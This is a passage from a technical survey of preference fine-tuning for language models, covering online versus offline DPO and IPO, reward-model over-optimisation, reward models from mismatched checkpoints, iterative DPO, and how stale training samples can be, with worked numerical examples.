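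5. The golden model compared each policy's responses to 2,048 prompts with those of a fixed, strong policy.

The team compared policies at equal KL divergence from the starting model. In both online and offline runs, the win rate rose and then fell as KL divergence increased, which is over-optimization. But the online policies won more often at a given KL divergence, and they reached a higher peak on all four datasets. The difference in peaks was large for summarisation and helpfulness and smaller for the other two.

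The design favoured offline training in two ways. The team tried several learning rates, penalties and run lengths offline but only one setting online. The offline policy also learned from the golden model's own labels, while the online policy learned from a smaller model that imitated those labels. Online training had the advantage of more computation, though, which the team did not try to equalise.

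The team had fine-tuned the starting model on both responses of every pair, pooled from all four datasets, so the fixed data already resembled what the model wrote. The experiment therefore compares data that were roughly on-policy at the start of training with data that were on-policy at every step, and doesn't measure the effect of using an unrelated model's responses.

### Five explanations for the gap

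The team considered five possible reasons for the online advantage. The first was that online training covers a wider range of responses, because the policy keeps changing. To test this, they saved all the pairs from an online run and trained a new policy on them offline. Training on the pairs in their original order is mathematically the same as the online run, and the training losses matched to within about 0.1% for most of the run. They then shuffled the pairs.

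The shuffled run did little better than ordinary offline training. It had the same prompts, responses and labels as the online run, only in a different order, so a lack of suitable responses in the dataset can't explain why it did worse. A little shuffling did no visible harm, and performance dropped only once the order was thoroughly mixed. So the samples need to come from a recent policy, but not necessarily the current one.

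One exception was the Chatbot Arena data, where the shuffled run came close to the online run. In practice, nobody could obtain such a shuffled dataset without first doing the online run.

The second explanation was that the fixed datasets contain mediocre responses. To test this, the team generated both responses in every pair with the final online policy, which had a high win rate, and labelled the pairs with the golden model. Offline training on these better responses barely improved on the starting model. High-quality responses are therefore not enough on their own, though they may still help when they are also close to what the model being trained generates.

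This result is also hard to reconcile with IPO's theory. If the online run had converged, its final policy would satisfy IPO's formula for the optimal policy with itself as μ, so offline training on its responses should have recovered roughly the same policy, but the resulting policy was far worse. The team suggests that the formula fails because it assumes μ can produce every response, whereas a trained policy effectively produces only a small part of the possible responses.

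The third explanation concerned how well policies classify responses. A policy trained with IPO can also predict which of two responses wins, by comparing their log-ratios. The proxy preference models reached about 70% to 90% accuracy on their training pairs, while the offline policies peaked at about 70%. Among the policies, however, accuracy did not predict response quality. Online policies produced better responses than offline ones, even though they classified the original pairs at slightly below chance.

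Suppose, for example, that only one in 10,000 of a policy's answers resembles the winner of some pair, and one in 10,000 resembles the loser. Training could make the first kind ten times as common as the second, so that the policy classifies the pair correctly, while changing fewer than one answer in 1,000. Pairs sampled from the policy itself contain the kinds of answer it often gives, so training on them affects its output more directly. Consistent with this, the offline policies lowered the probability of the dataset's preferred responses even more than the online ones did. Better accuracy on a fixed set of pairs is therefore not enough to close the gap, though the proxy's accuracy on fresh samples could still partly explain it.

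The fourth explanation was that the online advantage came from using a loss that makes one response more likely and another less likely. The team replaced IPO with plain supervised training on the winner of each pair. The online advantage remained, except on the Chatbot Arena data. This time, however, the shuffled run closely matched the online run, so the order of the responses hardly mattered with this loss.

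Fifth, the team trained policies with 3 and 11 billion parameters to test whether larger models would close the gap between online and ordinary offline training. That gap shrank slowly. On two of the three tasks they compared, the gap between online and shuffled training shrank much faster, so the range of responses explained more of the online-offline gap in larger models. The team also used smaller batches and adjusted the number of steps for these models, so size was not the only change.

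### What helped offline training

After testing these explanations, the team looked for fixed datasets that worked better. They kept the prompts, the golden labeller and the loss the same but changed which model generated the response pairs, so this is the closest of their tests to the ideal experiment. The pairs came from the starting model and from the online policy after 800 and 4,000 steps.

Pairing responses from the starting model with responses from the 800-step policy worked better than pairing responses from the 800-step and 4,000-step policies. Both datasets pair a weaker model with a stronger one, so the contrast between the responses does not explain the result. The original datasets, in which both responses resembled the starting model's output, were also hard to improve on. The team concludes that closeness to the starting model matters most.

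This supports choosing data that are on-policy at the start of a training round. But the models that wrote the new responses were all trained from the same starting model, and the later models' responses differed from the starting model's in quality and style as well as being less probable under it. An unrelated model could write responses that are just as improbable under the starting model but differ in other ways.

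### Whether coverage explains the gap

The team presents the shuffling test as evidence that coverage does not cause the gap. Song and colleagues, whose theorems are described earlier, hold that coverage separates the two kinds of training, but the two groups mean different things by "coverage".

Tang's team uses coverage to mean the range of responses in the dataset, while Song and colleagues ask whether the data cover every policy that training could reach. The shuffled dataset does well on the narrower test of covering a good policy, because it contains that policy's own samples, but it doesn't cover everything else an offline policy might start to write.

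Suppose training on the shuffled pairs accidentally makes a bad response more likely, and the online run never produced that response. No pair in the dataset includes it, so nothing pushes its probability back down. If the same thing happened during online training, the model would soon sample the response, and the proxy would probably mark it as the loser. The shuffled run can therefore fail even though its dataset contains plenty of good responses, as one would expect from the theory of Song and colleagues.

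The gains from HyPO, which penalises drift on fresh unlabelled samples, are some evidence that at least part of the benefit of fresh samples doesn't require labels, though the gains could have other causes.

The shuffling test cannot separate these causes, because shuffling both stops the policy from learning from pairs suited to its current stage and removes the correction it would get when it drifts outside the data. Adding HyPO's penalty to a shuffled run would help to tell them apart. The result would point to drift if the gap closed and to the order of the pairs if it remained.

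The evidence so far seems neither to establish nor to refute that coverage explains the gap. A dataset with the right responses isn't enough to close the gap for a small T5 model trained with IPO. It comes much closer with a supervised loss, on some datasets and in larger models.

### How the same comparisons can produce a better policy

The proxy preference model in the online runs was trained on the same pairs as the offline policy, so it added no new information about human preferences. Training against it still worked better than offline training. The improvement can only come from making better use of the information already in those pairs.

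Li, Xu and Yu (2023), in *Policy Optimization in RLHF*, studied this in a setting small enough to calculate. A prompt is a number s between 0 and 1, and there are four possible responses, a = 0, 1, 2 and 3. The true reward is

r(s,a) = (a + 1) cos(πs) + 2 sin(πs)/(a + 1)

where π is the ordinary circle constant. At s = 0.25 the best response is a = 3, with a reward of 3.18. At s = 0.75 it is a = 0, with a reward of 0.71. Because a reward model with the right form has to learn only two weights, 1 and 2, even a handful of comparisons lets it estimate the reward of every response to every prompt.

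Li and colleagues gave each of three methods 20 comparisons. DPO trained on those comparisons alone. The second method fitted a reward model and then optimised the policy over all four responses to the same prompts. The third did the same with 200 additional prompts that had no labels. On average over ten runs, the two methods with a reward model came closer to the best possible policy than DPO.

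The data policy and the reference policy both chose uniformly among the four responses, so the assumption held for the reference policy. No policy could make a response more than four times as likely as it was in the data. A mismatch between the source of the data and the model cannot explain DPO's disadvantage here.

The most surprising result came when the policy and the reward model had the same two features. With exact optimisation, all three methods would produce the same policy, whose weights are the reward model's fitted weights divided by β. The reported difference must therefore come from how far and in what direction the weights had moved when training stopped. This seems plausible with β = 0.01, because the policy's weights have to grow to 100 times the reward model's.

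Li and colleagues also gave the policy different features from the reward model, so that it could only approximate the ideal solution. Additional prompts then helped, because training on them improved the approximation across more of the prompts the policy would face. The same kind of misspecification makes DPO depend on how often each pair appears.

The pattern was similar with small neural networks, ten responses and 50 comparisons. Both methods that use a reward model clearly outperformed DPO. Using twice as many unlabelled prompts as comparisons gave better results than using only the original prompts, and adding more made little further difference.

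These toy problems show that a reward model can help, but not that it explains the gap in language models. The DeepMind experiments did have a similar result, though. On responses from successive stages of an online run, the proxy predicted the golden model's choices more accurately than policies of the same size did, although its accuracy fell as the responses drifted from its training data. The team suggests that predicting a preference directly is easier than encoding it in the probabilities of two long texts. The proxy also reads both responses together, which gives it an advantage unrelated to which model wrote them.

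### When fresh samples mattered and when they did not

Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, asked when on-policy sampling is worthwhile. They varied how stale the samples were. In the PPO tests, the policy generated 64 to 256 responses at a time and was then trained on them in groups of 64, so larger batches meant staler samples.

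Tajwar and colleagues first used artificial tasks that reward a response for its length, so that they would know the true reward exactly. They then used AlpacaFarm, a benchmark that simulates human preferences, with a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model. In these tests, "off-policy" means slightly outdated samples from the same model, not responses from another model.

| Task | Where the best responses lie | Comparisons behind the reward model | Effect of fresher samples |
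|---|---|---|---|
| Min Length: shorter is better | Rare for the starting model | Similar to the starting model's output | Faster learning and higher reward |
| Mode Length: closest to average length is best | Common for the starting model | Similar to the starting model's output | Little difference |
| Skew Length: shorter is better | Rare for the starting model | 95% artificially shortened | Faster learning, with larger gaps in the proxy reward than in Min Length |
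| AlpacaFarm: simulated human preferences | Not set by the experiment | The starting model's own responses | Higher reward |

On this evidence, fresh samples matter when training has to change the model a lot. If the starting model already writes good responses often, samples from before the last few updates are nearly as useful. Tajwar and colleagues expect real preference tasks to be more like the first case, because annotators tend to favour longer responses than people usually write.

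The Skew Length task is the closest to a test of comparisons from another source, because most of the responses used to train the reward model were unlike the starting model's. PPO still learned to write short responses, and so did DPO, without any new samples. But training on the shortened responses moved the model toward the task's goal, so the task doesn't show what would happen if the comparisons came from another source and also lacked the best responses.

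Training on stale samples wasn't always harmful. PPO did about as well with eight updates on each sample as with one. A method that imitates the best of several samples did better with two updates than with one, but worse with many more. Tajwar and colleagues attribute PPO's tolerance of stale samples to its clipping. The DeepMind team also found that a little shuffling did no harm, so PPO isn't the only method that tolerates some staleness.

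Tajwar and colleagues also tested a version of DPO that sampled new pairs of responses from the current policy and used a reward model to pick the better one in each pair. This version learned faster and reached better results than DPO on fixed data in both tasks where shorter responses were better. In the Mode Length task, all the methods did about equally well. They therefore treat fresh samples and the DPO loss as separate advantages that add up, with the samples supplying relevant responses and the loss helping the model learn from them quickly.

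In one experiment, Tajwar and colleagues did use other models' responses, training a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with DPO on UltraFeedback. Its reward rose by much more than with supervised training on the preferred responses alone. The probability of the preferred responses also rose, whereas it fell in the AlpacaFarm run with Pythia. They suggest this may be because responses from models of different ability are easier to tell apart, but the model and the dataset both changed between the two runs. The experiment shows that DPO can learn from other models' responses, but it doesn't show whether they are as good as the model's own, because there was no run on Mistral's own responses.

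### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Matrenok and colleagues ran a much broader comparison in 2025. They trained DPO, two related methods and their own quantile reward policy optimization (QRPO) in more than 200 settings each, varying the model, the dataset, the training parameters and the shift between the data and the model. The models were an 8-billion-parameter Llama and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral, and the datasets included UltraFeedback. QRPO performed best in chat and coding, but comparing the algorithms' averages over many settings doesn't isolate the effect of the source of the responses.

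Their explanation of why DPO can struggle is more relevant here. If a stronger model wrote both responses in a pair, both may be better than the trained model's usual responses. DPO still trains the model to make one of them less likely relative to the other, and can lower the probability of both.

QRPO avoids this by giving each response its own target, which depends on how it ranks among samples from the reference policy. If a response scores higher than a share q of those samples, its probability should change by a factor of

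exp(q/β) / (β(exp(1/β) − 1))

At β = 0.1, QRPO should make a response ten times as likely if it is better than all of the reference policy's samples, and about six times as likely if it is better than 95% of them. A median response should fall to about 7% of its original probability. If both responses in a pair are strong ones from another model, QRPO therefore raises the probability of both. So the harm from using other models' responses may depend partly on the loss, and a result for DPO may not hold for other methods.

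*CROCO* (Zhang, Basirat and Elliott, May 2026) revisited the question with two newer models, EuroLLM-9B and a 3-billion-parameter Aya model. Each model wrote 64 responses to each of 20,000 prompts, in English and six other European languages. A reward model trained on English preferences scored the responses. For each prompt, the highest-scoring response became the winner, and the one closest to two standard deviations below the average score became the loser. The model then trained on these pairs with DPO for one pass.

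Joint training on all seven languages changed EuroLLM-9B's score on EuroEval, a collection of tests in European languages, by between −1.3 and +1.2 points depending on the language, or by about 0.4 on average. The effect was clearer in open-ended writing, where the trained model won 53.8% to 58.4% of length-adjusted comparisons with the original when a Qwen model was the judge, and somewhat fewer with a second judge.

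Their supervised runs use the same loss and differ only in the responses, so they offer some evidence on whether the source of the data matters. Training on the answers in a public instruction dataset, machine-translated where necessary, lowered EuroLLM-9B's score by an average of 6.3 points over the seven languages, while training on the model's own best-scoring responses left the average unchanged. The source made almost no difference for the Aya model, whose score fell by 7.5 and 7.4 points. Authorship isn't the only difference between the two sets of responses for EuroLLM-9B, because the public answers had been through translation and a reward model had selected the model's own.

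Zhang and colleagues report that the gains from DPO require on-policy data. This is stronger than the finding they describe, which is that DPO helps less when the responses come from elsewhere. The average EuroEval gain from the model's own responses was also so small that a reduction would be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation between runs.

They also found that online preference training did no better than DPO on the fixed set of the model's own responses. This agrees with the 2024 finding that data close to the starting model are valuable, but it doesn't reproduce the advantage of drawing new samples throughout training. New samples may not have helped because the trained models stayed close to the starting model, which would have kept the first batch nearly on-policy until the end. Tajwar and colleagues would predict little benefit in that case.

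The quality of the other model's responses could also distort the comparison. Zhang and colleagues hypothesise that on-policy data matter more than the quality of the model that generates them. The comparison can support this only if the other model writes at least as well as EuroLLM-9B in the languages tested, because a weaker model's responses would probably give a smaller gain even if authorship made no difference. The case for the model's own responses would be much stronger if the other model wrote better and its responses still gave a smaller gain. Matching the two sets of responses on reward score for each prompt would remove most of the ambiguity. So would matching the gap between preferred and rejected responses, since a wider gap gives DPO an easier distinction to learn.

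## Reward models that fall behind the policy, and collecting new comparisons

A developer satisfies the reference version of the assumption exactly if the SFT model writes both responses in every comparison used to train the reward model. When PPO starts, the reward model scores the same kinds of response it was trained on. But PPO is meant to change what the policy writes, so the better it works, the less the responses resemble the reward model's training data.

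To see how this can go wrong, suppose that the SFT model in the sleep example also writes a fourth response, D, once in 10,000 attempts. D is four pages of padding and has a true reward of 0. About two of 10,000 comparisons include D, which is too few to determine its score. Longer answers won among A, B and C, so the reward model extends the pattern and gives D a score of 6. The reward model's scores for A, B and C are exactly right. The table shows the optimal policy for these scores as β falls.

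| Policy | Share of answers that are padding | Average score from the reward model | True average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 0.01% | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| β = 1 | 1.4% | 1.42 | 1.33 |
| β = 0.67 | 12% | 2.13 | 1.41 |
| β = 0.5 | 54% | 4.07 | 0.80 |
| β = 0.33 | 99% | 5.95 | 0.03 |

The average true reward and the average reward model score both rise at first. Then the true reward falls while the reward model's score keeps climbing. The reward model never changes, but its one mistake affects one response in 10,000 at the start and nearly all of them by the end.

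### Gao and colleagues' gold reward model

Nobody can fill in the last column for a real model without asking people to judge its responses at every stage. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided that expense by using a large reward model in place of people. The experiment worked like this:

1. They took a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project and treated its scores as the truth. They called it the "gold" reward model.
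2. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of the policy's own responses, always marking the higher-scoring one as preferred.
3. Smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from up to 90,000 of those pairs.
4. A policy was then optimised against each proxy, either with PPO or with best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.
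5. They tracked the gold score along the way.

The gold score rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the gold score under reinforcement learning followed

R(d) = d(a − b log d)

and under best-of-n sampling it followed d(a − bd), where a and b are constants fitted to each setting. To test the second formula, they fitted it to results with n up to 1,000, about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats.

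The constants determine how far a policy can be optimised against a proxy before the gold score starts to fall. With the made-up values a = 1 and b = 0.4, the gold score under reinforcement learning peaks at 1.79 when the KL divergence is 20 nats, and the whole gain is gone by 148 nats. Larger proxies had a smaller b, so their gold scores peaked at a higher value and a larger KL divergence. More comparisons also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 were barely better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times brought no improvement, unlike collecting four times as many.

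Adding a KL penalty made the gold score level off sooner but did not raise it at any given KL divergence, so the penalty worked much like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

Over-optimization happened even though the proxies' training data came from the policy itself and matched it at the start. It can also happen without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score.

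### Distribution shift, noise and labelling error

At least three kinds of error can make a reward model's scores differ from what people want, and new comparisons help with some more than others.

The simplest is noise. If the proxy score is the gold score plus independent random error, then picking responses with high proxy scores partly means picking lucky errors. When both parts follow normal distributions, Gao and colleagues show that each extra point of proxy score raises the expected gold score by

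Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise))

If the noise has a quarter of the gold score's variance, an extra proxy point corresponds to 0.8 gold points. The proxy overstates the improvement, but the gold score never falls.

In the experiments it did fall, so well-behaved noise can't be the whole explanation. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to distribution shift, in which the policy moves to responses unlike those in the comparisons, and patterns such as "longer is better" stop holding for these new responses. They link noise to the constant a and distribution shift to b. This is an interpretation, since they did not vary one cause while holding the other fixed, and noise with a different distribution could also produce a fall.

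*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes another way to detect when a policy is exploiting a preference model's errors. Anthropic's researchers split their comparisons in half, trained a preference model on each half, and trained policies against only one of them. The two models' scores agreed for roughly the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the model used in training gave higher scores than the other. But both halves came from the same sources, and the researchers acknowledge that the test would miss failures the two models share.

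Asking the same annotators to compare newer responses would reduce distribution shift but might not reduce labelling errors. The gold-model experiments didn't have such errors because their labels were correct by definition, but human annotators sometimes choose a response that only looks good. For example, Anthropic's crowdworkers often preferred responses with web links that didn't work.

### When the reward model and the policy come from different models

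A reward model can also match the policy poorly because of the checkpoint it was built from. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found this in *RewardBench 2* while checking whether their benchmark predicts how useful a reward model will be.

The benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six areas, including factuality, maths and safety. For most prompts, a reward model has to give its highest score to the one correct response out of four, so guessing scores 25%. The team then used the reward models in best-of-16 sampling, where the SFT version of Tülu 3 8B wrote 16 answers to each question and the reward model picked one. They also ran PPO starting from the same SFT model, with 17 different reward models supplying the rewards. The SFT model averaged 54.1 over nine tests before PPO. The table leaves out three reward models that the team deliberately trained on reversed labels.

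| Reward model built from | Comparisons it learned from | Benchmark score | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | Tülu | 49.8–60.0 | 48.0–53.6 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Tülu 3 8B | Tülu and Skywork | 64.8–68.7 | 51.7–53.8 | 59.8–60.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tülu | 69.4 | 54.7 | 56.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tülu and Skywork | 71.9–72.9 | 55.7–56.4 | 54.5–55.8 |
| Tülu 3 8B | Skywork | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |

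The reward models built from Llama had the highest benchmark scores and were the best at picking among 16 answers, but they produced some of the weakest policies. Three of the runs used the same comparisons, learning rate and number of passes through the data. In these runs, the policy reached 60.4 with the reward model built from Tülu, but 54.5 and 55.8 with the two built from Llama, so most of the gain disappeared. A smaller KL penalty did not close the gap.

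The difference comes from the checkpoint that each reward model started from, not from the source of the responses, since the comparisons were identical. Malik and colleagues describe it as a mismatch of "lineage", but the lineages are close, as Tülu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct both descend from the same Llama base model. The team did not test less closely related models, because PPO is hard to set up when the reward model and the policy tokenize text differently.

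The best-of-16 results suggest that the problem begins when the policy changes during training. In that test, the reward model scores only answers written by the starting policy, and picking the best of 16 shifts the output distribution by at most about 1.8 nats. Across 113 reward models, benchmark scores and best-of-16 results had a correlation of 0.87. The Llama-based reward models fell behind only when PPO let the policy change in response to their scores. This fits the drift explanation, but the team did not measure how the reward models' accuracy changed during PPO.

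A bias towards familiar text might also contribute. On 977 prompts answered by eight models, reward models ranked answers from their own base model slightly higher than other reward models did. A reward model built from Llama might therefore push Tülu towards Llama's style, whether or not that improves its answers. The evidence for lineage comes from only three Llama-based reward models and one starting policy. Training a Llama policy against Tülu-based reward models would show whether the mismatch is the cause or these Llama-based reward models work badly with PPO.

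The last row of the table comes closer to testing the source of the responses. Malik and colleagues attribute its weaker PPO results to unfamiliar prompts, since the PPO runs used Tülu's prompts. But the Tülu comparisons also include responses written by the SFT policy, while the Skywork set was selected from existing preference datasets. Prompts, responses, labels and dataset size (80,000 comparisons against 270,000) all changed together, so these runs don't show how much each contributed.

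Among the reward models in the table that matched the policy, a higher benchmark score did not mean a better result from PPO. The policy reached 60.2 with the reward model that scored 49.8, and 59.8 with the one that scored 68.7. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) had already found a negative correlation between scores on the original RewardBench and results after RLHF among the top reward models of the time. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply the recipe behind a high-scoring reward model to their own checkpoint instead of downloading the reward model.

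A mismatch doesn't always prevent learning. Nearly all of Anthropic's comparisons came from models with 52 billion parameters, but policies more than 50 times smaller still improved when trained against preference models built from those comparisons. Training was less stable for the smaller policies, which the researchers attributed to differences between those policies' responses and the ones used to train the preference models.

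### Asking people again

The direct remedy for drift is to have people compare the new policy's responses. Anthropic's researchers had noticed that their preference models became less reliable at high scores, and they blamed a shortage of comparisons between good responses. Each round of their solution had three steps:

1. Train the best policy the current data allows, and let crowdworkers compare its responses.
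2. Mix the new comparisons with all the earlier ones and train new preference models.
3. Train a new policy against them and put it in front of the crowdworkers.

They repeated this roughly every week. RLHF tends to make a policy's responses less varied, so they gave the crowdworkers several versions of the policy at once to keep the data diverse.

To measure the effect, the researchers trained two 52-billion-parameter policies for helpfulness with the same settings and equal numbers of comparisons. One used about 44,000 comparisons from the original model. The other used about 15,000 from each of three sources: the original model, rejection sampling and the weekly RLHF models. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy, and extra data can't be the reason because the datasets were the same size. But only a third of the second dataset came from the RLHF models, and another third came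 from rejection sampling, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from fresh policy samples rather than better responses in general. The researchers also think the crowdworkers probably improved during the project.

The policies trained with the weekly data still scored lower with crowdworkers than the preference model predicted. Much of the gap arose because the policy wrote only the last reply in each training conversation, after other models had written the earlier ones, while the models compared in the tests wrote every reply. Sampling new responses to old prompts would not remove this mismatch.

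Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate what repeated rounds could be worth. If the policy covers the total distance d in k equal rounds, each with a newly trained reward model, the gold score becomes

R(d) = d(a − b log d + b log k)

With the same made-up constants, training to 148 nats with a single reward model erases the entire gain in gold score. With four rounds over the same distance, the gold score would be 6.75, more than three times the best result from one reward model. This assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances d add up, which Gao and colleagues did not test. The extra term contains only b, so if their interpretation is right, new rounds help with distribution shift but not with noise.

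Meta ran a much larger programme. According to *Llama 2* (2023), it collected more than a million comparisons in 14 weekly batches, sampling responses from better versions of the chat model as they became available. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers build such models, quotes Meta as saying that it used open datasets to bootstrap the reward models while it collected its own data. These included the Anthropic and OpenAI comparisons, whose responses the Llama models hadn't written.

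As the Llama 2 models improved, annotators found their responses harder to tell apart, and the share of pairs rated "negligibly better" or "unsure" rose sharply. The same thing happened at Anthropic, where the final preference model predicted 74% of held-out labels for the original model's responses, 70% for rejection sampling and 67% for the weekly RLHF models. Each close comparison carries less information, so new rounds become more expensive as the easy improvements run out. Confirming that people prefer one response 55% of the time takes about 25 times as many votes as confirming a 75% preference.

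### Iterative DPO and online AI feedback

DPO has no reward model that can go stale, but its dataset can. Iterative DPO replaces the dataset in rounds:

1. Sample two or more responses to each prompt from the current policy.
2. Have a person, a reward model or a language model pick a winner and a loser.
3. Train the policy on these pairs with the DPO loss.
4. Make the new policy the starting point and, in many versions, the new reference policy, then repeat.

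The safety runs by Xu and colleagues followed this pattern, using a learned reward model as the labeller. *Online Self-Preferring Language Models* (2024) describes self-rewarding language models, in which the model being trained judges its own responses.

Because step 4 resets the reference policy, nothing limits how far the policy moves from the original SFT model over several rounds, even though each round keeps it near its latest reference. Each exact round multiplies a response's probability by a factor proportional to exp(r/β), so two rounds multiply it by a factor proportional to exp(2r/β), as one round with half the β would. In the original sleep example with β = 1, the first round gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53, and the second gives 0.04, 0.16 and 0.80. If the same faulty reward model labels every round, the result is the same as optimising harder against it.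 With the reference fixed at the SFT model, further exact rounds would not change the optimum.

Online AI feedback, which Guo and colleagues introduced in 2024, shortens the round to a single training step. As *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes it, the current model writes two responses at each step, another language model picks the better one, and the policy updates on that pair with the loss from DPO, IPO or a similar method. This satisfies the current-policy version of the assumption as closely as any method can, but it is impractical with human annotators. A run of 5,000 updates with 128 pairs each needs 640,000 labels. Collecting them would take several weeks even at the average rate of the Llama 2 programme, and the training hardware would be idle between steps.

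A judge that only picks the better response doesn't show how much better it is. In *Direct Advantage Regression*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked the judge for scores instead, then trained the policy on its own responses with supervised fine-tuning, weighting them by those scores. The AI scores agreed with human judgements more often than the AI preferences did. In evaluations with GPT-4-Turbo and on MT-Bench, the method did better than both online AI feedback and online RLHF. Online AI feedback also uses online responses, so the improvement over it must come from the kind of label or how training uses it, not from fresher data.

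### How old the responses can be

Large systems often train on slightly old responses to save time. The usual measure of this staleness is lag, the number of updates between the policy version that generated a response and the version being trained on it. In the schedule that Noukhovitch and colleagues describe, the last of four mini-batches has a lag of three.

Several measurements from 2026 suggest that a lag of a few updates does little harm. *Adaptive Scheduling Pipeline for Multi-Instance Asynchronous Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports no visible loss at a lag of about 3.3 when training a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on maze puzzles with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a relative of PPO that compares each response with others to the same prompt instead of using a critic. But the run lasted only 30 iterations, and problems can take longer to appear. In *Stale but Stable*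 (2026), two runs differed only in lag. The test score stayed near 0.30 at a lag of 1, but at a lag of 8 it reached about 0.34 and then fell to 0.14 by step 449.

Staleness can also slow learning without causing a collapse. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) varied the maximum lag allowed in training and found that higher limits slowed early learning. The paper separates the lag that builds up while the model writes a response from the lag that builds up while the finished response waits for training. This distinction is useful because a developer can shorten the wait without changing how long the model takes to write.

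Comparing the accuracy of fresh and stale responses can mislead because stale responses tend to come from harder problems. Hard problems lead to longer answers, which are more likely to be unfinished when the policy updates and so end up with a higher lag. In *DORA*'s logs, 58.9% of fresh responses were correct, compared with 55.6% of those with a lag of one. The gap disappeared when the comparison was limited to problems of similar difficulty. This shows that slightly stale responses are about as good as fresh ones, but not that training on them works equally well.

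Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, explain why a large lag can destabilise training. Many methods weight a stale response by its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote it. As the two policies diverge, a few responses get very large weights and dominate the update. If one response in a batch of 100 has a weight of 100 and the others have a weight of 1, the batch is statistically equivalent to only about four equally weighted responses. Their method measures this reduction in effective batch size and makes smaller updates when the reduction is large. They report stable training at a lag of 128 steps.

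How much staleness is tolerable therefore depends heavily on the algorithm. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) reports that a method designed for older samples matches or beats GRPO on competition maths and programming, and learns more from each sample. Developers who want no staleness can still save time with the method in *Periodic Asynchrony* (2025), which overlaps sample generation with training while keeping every update strictly on-policy.

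Most of these experiments used maths, puzzles or other tasks with answers that a program can check. Updating the model eight times doesn't change whether a solution it wrote earlier is correct. The results therefore show how old a response can be, but provide little evidence about how old a reward model can be.

### The labeller can be out of date too

The main objection to collecting new responses applies when a fixed reward model labels them. The new pairs are on-policy for the policy being trained, but the reward model still learned from the old ones, so the requirement that data match the policy now applies to the reward model's training set.

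In the three-response example of coverage, the true rewards were 1, 0 and −1, but the reward model had learned 1, 0 and 2 because no comparison included the third response. Suppose the policy now produces the first and third responses, and the reward model is used to label them. It gives the third a 73% chance of winning, so training on fresh pairs labeled this way reinforces the mistake. In 100 human comparisons, the first response would win about 88 times instead of the 27 that the reward model predicts, so the error would be obvious.

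A fixed labeller can still be useful despite this objection, since the online runs in the DeepMind experiments used one and beat offline training. But relabelling can only make better use of what the reward model has already learned. *D2PO* (2024) reports that models can label new responses reliably if they are updated with new trusted preferences during training. In that design, the reward model supplies most of the labels, and a smaller number of trusted labels keeps it up to date.

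A general language model used as a judge has an advantage over a reward model because it has seen far more kinds of text than any preference dataset contains. It can still make consistent errors that the policy learns to exploit, and new samples don't correct those errors if the same judge labels them. *RLTHF* (2025) shows how much the labeller can matter when the responses stay the same. On Anthropic's HH data, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet judging the results, DPO with human labels won 55.7% of comparisons with the SFT model, while DPO with GPT-4o's labels won 49.2%, no improvement. On Reddit summarisation, the figures were 60.2% with human labels and 59.2% with GPT-4o's. The responses came from fixed datasets, so the test doesn't show whether the gap would grow as a policy drifts.

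Unfamiliar responses are less of a problem for people than for a reward model, because people don't depend on a preference dataset in the same way. But their judgments are inconsistent. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their own crowdworkers only about 63% of the time, and choosing between responses gets harder as the policy improves.

Labels from automatic checks are the least affected by drift. A program passes or fails a test case regardless of which model wrote it. But the check has to measure what the developer wants, and no test case can grade advice about sleep. Automatic checks can be unreliable even in maths. When Malik and colleagues built the maths part of their benchmark, exact-match checkers mishandled rounding, units and long answers. They used a language model to compare the answers, found that it also made mistakes, and ended up checking every example by hand.

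But cost limits how often each source of feedback can be used. A test suite or a small reward model is usually cheap enough to run at every step. A strong AI judge costs more, especially if it reasons at length before answering. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.5 as an expert judge, with up to 32,000 tokens of reasoning, but calls training directly on its scores impractical. The paper instead uses the judge's written feedback to teach a cheaper model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to supply the rewards. New rounds of human feedback are the most demanding, and *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) calls them effective but expensive and slow.

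Developers can reduce that expense by choosing carefully which comparisons people label. In the *RLTHF* experiments, a reward model first learned from AI labels, and people then corrected only 6% of the HH comparisons and 7% of the summarisation ones. The reward model then relabelled the full datasets, and DPO produced better policies with these labels than with human labels on every pair. If developers applied the same approach to a policy's new responses, people would focus on the comparisons where the reward model is most likely to have fallen behind.

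## Reweighting old comparisons to match the current policy

Collecting comparisons from each new policy takes time and money, even if people check only a small share of the labels. Importance weighting is cheaper because it needs no new responses or labels. It changes how much each old comparison counts in the loss, depending on how likely the current policy is to generate that pair of responses.

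### The weight for one comparison

Suppose the data policy μ draws the two responses independently. A record in which y_w beat y_l then turns up with a probability proportional to

μ(y_w|x) · μ(y_l|x) · P(y_w preferred to y_l | x)

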